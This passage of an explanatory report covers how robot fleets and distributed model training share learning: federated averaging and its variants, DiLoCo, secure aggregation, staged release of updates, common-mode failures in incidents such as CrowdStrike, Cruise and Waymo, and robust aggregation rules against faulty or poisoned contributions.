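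*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that federated averaging is the same as ordinary training spread over several machines if every participant takes one training step per round on an equal number of examples. Taking more steps per round reduces communication, but lets the participants' weights drift apart before the centre averages them.

Working in rounds also makes faster agents wait for slower ones. *Learning from Fleet Experience* replayed the 96-robot run under a rule that every robot still collecting had to finish an attempt before each policy update. The fleet would have collected 33% as many attempts, because each round would have lasted as long as the slowest robot's attempt and pause. Federated systems can reduce this loss by accepting late contributions or leaving out slow participants.

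### Why averaging goes wrong when data differ

Suppose two robots each have a policy with a single weight, w. Robot A's loss, a measure of its error, is w²/2, so its best value of w is 0. Robot B's loss is 9(w − 1)²/2, so its best value is 1. At the same distance from each robot's best value, B's loss is nine times A's.

The best shared value minimises the sum of the two losses. The slope of that sum is w + 9(w − 1), which is zero at w = 0.9. This is close to B's optimum because B's loss rises nine times as fast as A's at the same distance from their respective optima. If each robot instead trains until it reaches its own optimum and the centre averages the results, the shared value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The total loss there is 1.25, compared with 0.45 at w = 0.9.

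Another round doesn't help, since A returns to 0 and B to 1. The average contains the two destinations and leaves out how much each robot's error rises on the way to the other's. Averaging more often keeps that information. If both robots take steps of 0.1 times the slope, repeated rounds settle on these values:

| Local steps per round | Value that the rounds settle on | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
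| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Real networks have billions of weights, and many settings of those weights can work equally well, so averaging often does less harm than in this example. But the example shows why the harm depends on both how much the agents' data differ and how much they train between exchanges.

### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and personal models

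FedProx adds a penalty of (μ/2)(w − w₀)² to each robot's loss, where w₀ is the value the centre sent out. The penalty reduces how far a robot moves in one round. In the two-robot example, full local training with FedProx settles on 9(1 + μ)/(18 + 10μ), which is 0.64 when μ is 1, 0.83 when μ is 9, and approaches 0.9 as μ grows. A larger μ also slows convergence. Each round covers 70% of the remaining distance to the final value when μ is 1, but only 30% when μ is 9.

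SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Every participant keeps an estimate cₖ of the slope of its own loss, and the centre keeps the average of those estimates, c. Each participant then trains with its own slope minus cₖ plus c. At w = 0.9, robot A's slope is 0.9, robot B's is −0.9 and the average is 0. With these values as the estimates, A's corrected slope is w − 0.9 and B's is 9(w − 1) + 0.9. Both are zero at w = 0.9, so both robots stay at the best shared value however long they train. However, robots have to store the corrections and send them along with the weights, which roughly doubles the traffic. The corrections also become outdated when a robot seldom takes part.

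Personal models let each robot have its own answer instead of a single shared one. Robot A could keep w = 0 and robot B w = 1, and neither would have any error, but they would learn nothing from each other. A common compromise is to share part of the network and let each robot train the rest separately.

Duan and colleagues tried this compromise with SmolVLA, a small policy that had done badly with ordinary averaging. When participants shared the part that processes images and language but kept their own movement parts, their success on their own tasks averaged 85.75%, compared with 75.25% for the single averaged model on all tasks. But the centre no longer had a usable policy, because the shared part scored 0% when tested without a participant's movement part. A new robot would therefore need its own training before it could do anything.

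Duan and colleagues also compared plain averaging with FedProx and with FedAdam, in which the centre adapts the size of its steps to past changes. Plain averaging scored 97.5%, FedAdam 96.25% and FedProx 94.25%. This is weak evidence against FedProx and FedAdam, because they were tested on π0.5, for which averaging already worked almost perfectly, and FedProx was tested with only one penalty strength. SmolVLA would have been a better test because it had far more room for improvement. The comparison did not include SCAFFOLD.

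### Balancing pooled records

Pooling raw records avoids the averaging problem, because the centre can minimise all the agents' losses together. It still has to decide how often to train on each kind of record. If robot A supplied nine times as many records as B and the centre sampled every record equally often, the combined loss would be 9w²/2 + 9(w − 1)²/2. The loss would be lowest at w = 0.5 again, this time because A's records outnumber B's.

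SOP faced this kind of imbalance. It started with about 100 hours of data on grocery restocking but only 30 hours each on folding laundry and assembling boxes. Sampling in proportion to hours would have devoted 62.5% of training to groceries. SOP gives each of its M tasks an equal share, 1/M, and then divides each task's share between new fleet experience and older demonstrations. The fraction that goes to new experience is

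ω = exp(α · L_new) / (exp(α · L_new) + exp(L_old))

where L_new and L_old are the policy's average losses on the two kinds of data over the last 200 training steps. The factor α is greater than 1, which tilts the choice towards new experience. If α were 2, with losses of 0.5 on new data and 0.2 on old data, new experience would get 69% of the task's samples. Once its loss fell to 0.1, it would get 50%. SOP never lets the fraction fall below 20% or rise above 80%.

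The upper limit helps protect against forgetting. A network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so training on one skill can overwrite another. Suppose the centre first trains the example policy on robot A's records until w = 0, then trains only on B's. The weight moves to 1, and A's loss rises from 0 to 0.5, because A's records no longer affect the training. Reserving at least a fifth of each task's samples for older demonstrations preserves some of the earlier data's influence on the weights.

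Mixing in old records protects only skills that still appear in the stored data. Pan and colleagues leave open how a fleet could keep acquiring new skills without losing old ones. The problem is harder for a federated fleet, because the centre has no old records to mix in. It has to rely on participants to keep theirs, and a skill can fade if the robots that practised it leave the fleet.

### Federated and central training of robot policies

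Duan and colleagues compared federated averaging with central training on 40 simulated tasks, giving each of the eight participants five tasks of its own. They then trained π0.5 to stack cubes with real robot arms, at two sites in one experiment and three in another. Two other projects tested methods designed for participants that differ from one another. *FedVLA* (2025) used four simulated household tasks, and *RoboFL* (2026) used eight tasks from the simulated benchmark RLBench.

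| Experiment | Central training | Federated averaging | Project's own federated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5, simulated | 97.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Duan and colleagues, GR00T N1.7, simulated | 96.75% | 91.0% | – |
| Duan and colleagues, SmolVLA, simulated | 90.0% | 75.25% | – |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5, two real sites | 70.8% | 55.0% | – |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5, three real sites | 67.8% | 43.3% | – |
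| *FedVLA*, simulated | 65.0% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| *RoboFL*, simulated | 52.75% | 27.75% | 41.25% |

The first three rows suggest earlier training matters a great deal. π0.5 had already trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and SmolVLA on about 100. Duan and colleagues argue that a well-trained model needs only small changes to learn the new tasks, so the participants' weights stay close together and average well. SmolVLA's weights have to change more, so its copies drift apart. LoRA results fit this pattern, since LoRA matched full training for π0.5 but lowered SmolVLA's score by another 20 points. The explanation is plausible, though the three policies also differ in size and design.

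On real arms, even π0.5 did much worse with federated averaging. Every site used the same model of arm, the SO-101, but the recorded angles for one wrist joint at two sites were about 102 degrees apart and didn't overlap. Arms that are calibrated differently can record the same angle for different physical positions. The averaged policy usually reached the right cube, then failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely. Central training has an advantage here because a single network can learn to connect each site's camera view with its joint readings. Calibrating the arms to a common zero might help more than a better averaging rule, but Duan and colleagues did not test that.

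Averaging did help π0.5 when the researchers swapped the positions of objects in the simulated scenes. The federated version succeeded in 43% of trials and the centrally trained version in 23%. The researchers suggest that each participant memorised its own layouts and that averaging the participants' updates cancelled much of what they didn't have in common. SmolVLA barely benefited, scoring 0.5% with federated training and 0% without it.

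*RoboFL* found that averaging harmed some tasks much more than others. The averaged policy never succeeded at putting rubbish in a bin or a phone on its base, while a single centrally trained model scored 60% and 50% on these tasks. But the averaged policy closed a fridge in 72% of trials, compared with 46% for the central model. *RoboFL*'s method recovered about half of the overall gap between the two. On another benchmark, RoboTwin, the method beat central training that adjusted only a small part of the model.

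The near-tie between *FedVLA* and central training is limited evidence, because the results seem to come from few trials. The published scores are all consistent with 15 trials per task. If that is the number used, the gap between *FedVLA* and central training is one trial out of 60. Even the lead over plain averaging would be only seven trials, which could be chance.

Federated methods can also look better than they are if they get more computation than central training. In the real-robot experiments of *Co-VLA* (2026), four participants each trained for as many steps as the central learner, so the federated system processed four times as many training samples. Central training still reached success rates of 92.5% to 100%. *Co-VLA* beat the other federated methods in that test, but a fair comparison with central training would use the same total computation for both.

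For a fleet with one owner, these results favour pooling the raw records unless privacy or law prevents it. For separate owners who won't share records, federated training of a strong existing model is a reasonable choice, provided they test the trained model on each site's real robots.

### Low-communication training of large models

Companies that train language models have used the same ideas to reduce communication between distant chips. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange information at every step, which is slow when the chips are in different cities. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. With eight groups, it performed about as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less, according to a 2026 ZDNet Korea article on Google's AI infrastructure.

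DiLoCo differs from federated averaging in how the centre uses the changes. If M groups start from weights θ and group m reaches θₘ, the centre computes

Δ = (1/M) Σₘ (θ − θₘ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as the slope of a loss and takes a step with momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one. This works much better than plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google.

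A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, so the network doesn't have to carry the whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo also removes most of the waiting. The centre updates a fragment as soon as a minimum number of groups have reported, and slower groups catch up later. The centre weights each group's contribution by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. A group that processed half as many tokens as another in the same number of steps therefore gets a quarter of the weight.

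The minimum number of reports the centre waits for matters less than a short delay after they arrive. In a test with eight groups of unequal speed, waiting for all eight kept the system productive 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks and 37.6% on vision benchmarks. Proceeding after a single report raised productive time to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. Adding a brief grace period for other groups to join kept productive time at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3% and 37.0%.

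Decoupled DiLoCo performed about as well as standard training for models of up to 9 billion weights, using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, it did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard system that could also drop failed chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The 96 robots uploaded their records at about 5 Gbit/s, the top of that range.

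Other groups have trained larger models over ordinary connections. The company 0G Labs (2026) reports that it worked with China Mobile in 2025 to train a 107-billion-weight model over 1 Gbit/s links. Its announcement also describes Covenant-72B, which 70 contributors trained through Bittensor, a decentralised AI network.

These results don't settle the question for robots, because language-model engineers can shuffle the text so that every group trains on a similar mixture, which makes the groups' best weights similar. A robot fleet can't even out the differences between its kitchens this way. Even with text, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats the loss of quality from infrequent averaging as a central limitation, and Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately to make combining them more stable.

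### Sharing without a centre

Agents can also combine what they have learned without a centre. In gossip averaging, each agent repeatedly averages its weights with those of a few others. Suppose four agents have the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for one weight. If the first two average their values and the last two do the same, the values become 2, 2, 10 and 10. If each agent then averages with one from the other pair, all four hold 6, the overall average, although no machine collected all the values.

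*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) applies this approach to language models. Its groups of chips never synchronise exactly, but they mix their weights and recent changes often enough to keep their copies of the model similar. Training worked about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo, wasted less computing time and coped better with communication failures.

Gossip is still meant to produce one shared model. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio et al., 2024) describes a looser arrangement called shared-experience lifelong learning. Each agent learns a series of tasks over its lifetime, keeps its own knowledge and exchanges parts of it with other agents. A robot that has learned to open jars could pass that skill to one that needs it, without either adopting the other's entire policy. The article reviews progress towards such systems and leaves open when agents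 should share and what they should send.

Ge, Li and colleagues had built a version for recognising images a year earlier, in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023). All their agents contain the same fixed network. Each agent adds small modules for the tasks it learns and sends them to the others, along with a summary that helps the receivers recognise when to use each module. With 102 tasks spread among the agents, every agent could have the modules for all of them. Because a new module doesn't alter the old ones, learning a task doesn't erase earlier tasks. But the common network can't improve, and a module for one task does little to help with another.

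*OpenKAGE* applies lifelong sharing to language-model agents, but it brings back a kind of centre, because one merging agent maintains the shared graph. If that agent were lost, the shared graph would stop growing, but the other agents would still have their own memories and skill libraries.

Removing the centre removes a bottleneck and prevents one operator from being able to read everyone's contributions there. However, it becomes harder to know which agents have which version of a skill, or to withdraw a bad one from all of them. For a fleet with one owner and a reliable network, a centre is usually simpler. Sharing directly between agents makes more sense for robots that often lose contact, or for owners who don't trust a common operator.

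### Secure aggregation and what still leaks

Even if a robot keeps its records to itself, the model updates it sends can still reveal them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the gradients a network computes during training. The attack works best when a participant trains on very few examples. Blending thousands of examples over hundreds of steps makes an update much harder to reverse, but doesn't guarantee privacy.

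Secure aggregation lets the centre learn the sum of the changes without seeing any individual change. In the best-known protocol, from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017), each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds the number to its change and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose robots A, B and C have changes of 4, 7 and −2. A and B share the secret number 50, A and C share −20, and B and C share 31. The robot that comes first in the alphabet adds the number:

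- A sends 4 + 50 − 20 = 34.
- B sends 7 − 50 + 31 = −12.
- C sends −2 + 20 − 31 = −13.

The three messages add up to 9, just as the original changes do, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. A real system does this for every weight, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock so that each message looks random on its own.

If C lost its connection before sending, its secret numbers would remain in the messages from A and B and spoil the total. To prevent this, participants split the keys to their secret numbers into pieces beforehand and distribute them. If enough participants remain, their pieces let the centre remove the missing robot's numbers. Each participant also adds a second mask of its own, so that the centre can't read a message that arrives after the others have revealed its sender's secret numbers.

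The sum itself can still reveal what one participant sent. In Duan and colleagues' experiment with two sites, secure aggregation would have given the sites no protection from each other, because either one could subtract its own change from the total. McMahan and Ramage described a version for Gboard in which the server could decrypt an average only if hundreds or thousands of users took part. Few robot fleets have that many separate owners. An operator that runs most of the participants could also isolate a genuine participant's change by subtracting the changes it already knows.

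The finished model can also leak training data, because a network sometimes memorises rare examples. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, but differential privacy reduces the risk. It limits the size of each participant's update and adds random noise to the total, so that the model comes out much the same whether or not any one participant took part. More noise gives stronger privacy but makes the model less accurate, especially in a small fleet, where fewer contributions dilute the noise.

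The timing of a household robot's updates can also reveal when people are at home if it joins a round only when idle and charging, even if nobody can read its weights. Secure aggregation also prevents the centre from inspecting each robot's contribution before adding it to the rest, so it hides harmful changes along with honest ones.

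## Releasing shared updates without failing everywhere at once

After the centre combines contributions into a new version of the policy, the agents still have to switch to it. They all receive the same weights, so any mistake in those weights reaches every agent. An engineer releasing an update has to decide when each agent switches, how many switch at first, and what would justify switching them back.

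### Version numbers and switching

In *SOP*, new weights usually reach a robot within seconds or tens of seconds, depending on model size, but robots switch only between attempts. If a robot changed policy halfway through folding a shirt, the record would mix the movements of two policies, and nobody could tell which had caused a failure.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each request a robot sent to the cloud policy identified the robot, the attempt and the step, and each reply added the policy version that produced it. Robots on the same task could be running different versions at the same time, so engineers need the version label to trace a failure to its source.

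A robot can behave differently with the same weights if its camera settings or control software change, so a version number is most useful if it identifies the whole combination of weights, settings and software that the engineers tested.

### How often to update

The same researchers tested three update intervals on phone packing with 16 robots, running 120 trials of each resulting policy. Updating the robots every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, every 1,500 steps gave 80.0%, and every 100 steps gave 75.0%, slightly below the starting policy's 79.2%.

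Their explanation is that a long interval delays the use of better policies, while a very short one may let too little experience build up under each version. This is plausible, but the evidence for a best interval is thin. The policies succeeded in 104, 96 and 90 trials respectively. Chance in the trials could easily explain the gap between 104 and 96, though probably not the gap between 104 and 90. Luck during training could also have affected the results, since there is only one reported result per interval. The best interval may also depend on fleet size, since a larger fleet gathers more experience between updates.

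This experiment measured how well the policy learned, but not how safe each version was to release. Safety is a separate reason to update less often.

### How sharing changes the risk

Suppose a company runs 100 robots. In one case, each robot has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. In the other, there is a 1% chance each day of a fault in something they all share, which would stop every robot. Both cases average one failure per day, but in the second, all 100 robots fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

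| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no robot fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that more than five fail | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

With independent faults, at least one robot is broken on most days, but five spares would cover the losses on all but about one day in 2,000. With the shared fault, most days are trouble-free, but spares don't help if they have the same fault, no matter how many there are. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail together from one shared cause.

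Most real fleets fall somewhere between the two cases. If N robots each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two robots' failures is ρ, the variance in the number of failures is

N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 1 when the correlation between failures (ρ) is 0 and about 10 when it is 1. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 3.3.

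Whether this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If a stopped robot only loses an hour's work, an owner might not mind which kind of fault it has. But a hundred stopped robotaxis can do more than a hundred times the harm of one, because they block each other's way out and overwhelm the people who would rescue them.

Agents can fail together because of a new update, an old defect in their common policy, shared infrastructure such as a network or a help desk, or an attacker who corrupts the training data. Language-model agents built on one model can also make the same mistake together.

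### Releasing to a small group first

The usual protection against a bad update is a staged release:

1. Engineers fix a version and test it in simulation and on test robots.
2. A small first group, often called the canary group, switches to the new version while the other robots keep the old one.
3. The engineers compare the two versions for a set period, looking at failures, human takeovers and speed.
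4. If the results are good, a larger group switches, and then a larger one again.
5. If the results are bad, the robots go back to the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

Suppose an update contains a fault that would disable all 100 robots, and releasing it to five robots first has a 90% chance of revealing the fault. The staged release reduces the expected loss from 100 robots to 14.5 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100).

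Both versions have to run at the same time, since a new type of box or a change in the lighting could otherwise look like an effect of the update. Differences between robots can also distort the comparison. In the 96-robot run, individual robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts, and a typical attempt lasted 0.6 minutes on one robot and 4.2 on another. A new version tested on ten robots might look worse simply because of which ten were chosen. One way to reduce this problem is for each robot in the first group to alternate between the old and new versions from one attempt to the next.

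A fault that stops every robot would be obvious within minutes, but small differences take longer to detect. If the old version succeeds in 98% of attempts and the new one in 96%, the failure rate has doubled. The engineers need about 1,140 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level. Ten robots, each working at the average rate of the 96-robot fleet, would take about 15 hours to make that many attempts.

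Rollback is easy in principle because engineers can restore old weights exactly, but the robot must still be able to receive them. Engineers must roll back the learner too, or its next update will build on the faulty weights. They also have to decide whether to keep the records from the faulty version, which they can find only if each record carries a version number.

### How long a test for rare faults takes

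Some faults appear only once in thousands of attempts. If a fault occurs with probability p in each attempt, the chance that n attempts pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the fault would appear, the company needs enough attempts for that chance to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, this comes to about 30,000 attempts. At 24 attempts a minute, the 96-robot fleet would need about 21 hours. One robot at the same average rate would need about 2,000 hours, or 83 days without a break. The fleet's actual run of 9,834 attempts had about a 63% chance of showing such a fault.

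A large fleet finds rare faults sooner but can also spread them sooner. Suppose the company needs a day to notice a faulty version and withdraw it. Working around the clock, 96 robots would make about 34,600 attempts in that day, and the fault would occur three or four times. A single robot would make 360 attempts, most likely without encountering the fault.

Faults take longer to find when an update goes to only part of the fleet first. Ten robots would need 200 hours to make 30,000 attempts, and in one day they would have only about a 30% chance of showing the fault. A short trial with a small group therefore protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones.

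Frequent updates make the problem worse because the count of test attempts starts again with each version. A fleet that learns continually can't test every version over 30,000 attempts. It could instead give every update to a supervised group of robots, and give the other robots only an occasional version that has passed the long test.

The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally likely in every attempt, independently of the others. Power cuts and network failures don't fit this assumption, because they hit every unit in a city on the same day and may not happen again for years. 30,000 attempts made in 21 ordinary hours would probably not include one. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo robotaxis ran out of battery during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours.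 Testing more cars on a normal day would not have revealed the problem.

Small tests can also miss faults that depend on the number of units. Ten cars that share a help desk will never fill its queue. Engineers can look for both kinds of fault by deliberately creating the conditions that trigger them, for example by cutting the network connection to a test group or sending the help desk a thousand simulated requests at once.

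### Four fleet failures

| Incident | What the units shared | Scale | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | An update | 8.5 million computers | Withdrawal of the update, then repair of crashed computers |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A driving policy | One collision; the same defect in 950 units | A pause in driverless service and corrected software |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Infrastructure: traffic signals and remote helpers | Over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, by an official count | A pause in service, retrieval of cars and a fleet-wide update |
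| Baidu, March 2026 | Unknown; analysts suspected the network or software | More than 100 cars | Suspension of service; no published technical repair by late April |

CrowdStrike's security software runs sensors on customers' computers, which send the company data about threats and receive updates in return. This resembles fleet learning, although the update that failed contained detection rules rather than a learned model.

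CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of rule, added in February 2024, that could check 21 pieces of information when the company's sensor supplied only 20. Tests did not expose the mismatch because they used a wildcard for the 21st item. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read that item. Four updates in March and April also worked normally. On 19 July, a new rule required the 21st item, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read past the end of its list. The program that checked updates before release had approved the file because it assumed that the sensor supplied 21 items.

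CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but rule updates did not go through those stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the faulty update went out at 04:09 UTC, and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024), or about 109,000 for every minute the update was available.

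Withdrawing the update protected computers that connected later, but it did not repair the ones that had crashed. Customers and CrowdStrike staff first repaired those by hand, and automated methods followed on 22 July. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July. Computers crashed as soon as Windows sent the sensor the next message of the relevant type, so releasing the update to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the fault quickly. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing rule updates in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and given customers more control over when they receive them. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

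Releasing the software to a first group of cars would probably not have caught the fault in Cruise's robotaxis. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but still hit them. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward, when it should have stayed where it was.

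Only one car was involved in the collision, but Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 units with the same software, all of them with the defect. After about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

By the 3/p rule, a test with a 95% chance of exposing such a fault would take 30 million to 300 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need between five months and more than four years to cover that distance. Simulation is a more practical way to look for a fault this rare, but it could expose this one only if someone thought to simulate a person lying in front of the car.

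Going back to a recent version would not have helped either, because the recall covered software dating back to October 2021. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the collision, citing its risk estimate and a decision by California's vehicle regulator, among other reasons. It then developed a correction and, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sent it over the air to its supervised test cars. The driverless cars were due to receive it before returning to service. Because the cars shared a policy, they all had the defect, but the investigation of one collision could also produce a repair for all of them.

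On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

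A single help desk can serve a whole fleet efficiently as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and the staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour. If a power cut triples the requests, the queue grows by 1,400 every hour. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.

San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure may count stops rather than separate cars, since Waymo's Bay Area fleet has more than 800 cars, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. In at least 63 instances, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers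 called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency workers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, saw this as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, though the decision to ask for confirmation was part of the shared policy. Waymo had introduced these requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

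Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. A staged release could show that this update is harmless on ordinary days, but only a simulation or another power cut could show whether it works.

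On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

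The public evidence does not show whether an update, the policy or the infrastructure was at fault. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reported that a recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered the cars' "safe stop". Designers have to consider what an emergency stop does when the whole fleet uses it, because a stop that may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street is dangerous when a hundred cars make it in fast traffic.

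Baidu had not explained the cause by late April. By then its Wuhan service was out of operation during an investigation, and China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze also kept other companies from adding cars, although their existing services continued. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the freeze ended in July.

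### Containing faults in the 96-robot run

The 96-robot fleet had frequent faults, but most affected only one robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* counts 30 incidents on 22 robots. Grouping incidents that began within two minutes of each other gives 19 events, or one every 22 minutes. Of the 30 incidents, 19 started with a computer or network fault, nine with the robot's hardware, and two with a robot that wasn't ready.

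The fleet lost a total of 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to the incidents. The researchers compared the ten minutes before 14 of the incidents with the ten minutes after. After a typical incident, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as before, and the figure never fell below 88%.

The system does this by restarting only the failed robot's software. Each robot stores its unfinished attempt locally, so a crash leaves no partial record in the cloud. Every reply from the cloud identifies the process that requested it, and a restarted robot discards replies to requests made before the restart. Without that check, the robot might carry out a movement calculated for a phone it was no longer holding. If a training computer fails, it resumes from a saved copy while the cloud keeps running the robots on the current policy.

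Restarting the whole fleet after each fault would have lost much more working time. If faults occur every T minutes and a restart takes R minutes, the fleet works for a fraction T/(T + R) of the time. With a fault every 22 minutes and a five-minute restart, that is 81%. Doubling the fleet would halve T and reduce the fraction to 69%. With local restarts, the fraction of time lost doesn't depend on fleet size, as long as each robot fails as often as before.

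Even this run had a small common-mode failure. Robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of each other when a host computer ran out of memory, and they stayed offline for the last 73 minutes of the run. The 1.3% figure seems to leave out some of that idle time, but including all of it would raise the loss to about 2% at most.

Restarting robots individually would not have protected the fleet from a fault in the policy, the six cloud servers or the single link to the cloud that all 96 robots shared. An hour without that link would have lost the fleet 96 robot-hours, more than eleven times the recorded loss from all 30 incidents. A second link or a simple backup policy stored on each robot would reduce that risk.

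## Screening contributions for faults and poisoning

Restarting a broken robot doesn't undo the effects of records it has already uploaded. If the wrist sensor on a lone robot reads ten degrees too high, only that robot learns from the wrong readings. In a fleet, the centre trains on those readings and sends the result to every robot, including those with working sensors.

### Faults, wrong labels, rare events and attacks

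A contribution can look wrong for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example in phone packing | Typical sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | A camera slips and films the box at an angle | One robot's records change from a certain moment | Repair the robot and drop its records since then |
| Wrong label | An operator marks a crushed box as a success | The label contradicts the images | Correct the label and keep the record |
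| Unusual but honest data | A leaking roof makes one table wet | The record is odd, but its images and sensor readings agree | Keep it and collect more like it |
| Poisoning | Someone alters records to corrupt the shared policy | Possibly none | Remove the records and investigate the source |

Wrong labels are probably common, given how quickly operators had to label attempts in the 96-robot run.

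Most of the theory ignores these distinctions and treats any contributor that might send arbitrary values as "Byzantine", a term from research on unreliable computers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, use it for crashes and faulty hardware as well as coordinated attacks. This lets one defence cover every cause, but treating a whole contributor as bad wastes its good records. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) instead gives less weight to suspicious examples within each contributor's data.

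### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose ten robots each propose a change to one weight. Nine propose 1 and a faulty robot proposes 100. The mean is 10.9, which is far from what any robot proposed. The median, the middle value when the proposals are in order, is 1.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that a single contributor can move any weighted average to any value, whatever the other robots send, provided it has some weight and nothing limits what it sends. Federated averaging is a weighted average, so it has no built-in protection against this.

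The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the contributed values for each weight in the network. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If nine robots send 1 and one sends 100, dropping one value from each end leaves eight 1s, which average 1. If two of the ten send 100, one of those values remains after trimming and the average is 13.4. Engineers therefore have to trim from each end at least the share of contributors they expect to be bad.

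Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole contributions. If there are n contributors and up to f of them may be bad, Krum works as follows:

1. For each contribution, it finds the n − f − 2 others that are closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours.
3. It selects the contribution with the lowest total.

In the example, with f = 1, each contribution has seven neighbours. Each contribution of 1 gets a total of 0, while the contribution of 100 gets 7 × 99² = 68,607. If the most distant contributions were counted, bad contributors could use extreme values to shift the overall centre towards one of their own.

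| Rule | Bad contributors tolerated | Out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20% at each end | Up to 20% | 2 |
| Krum, original proof | 2f + 2 < n | 3 |
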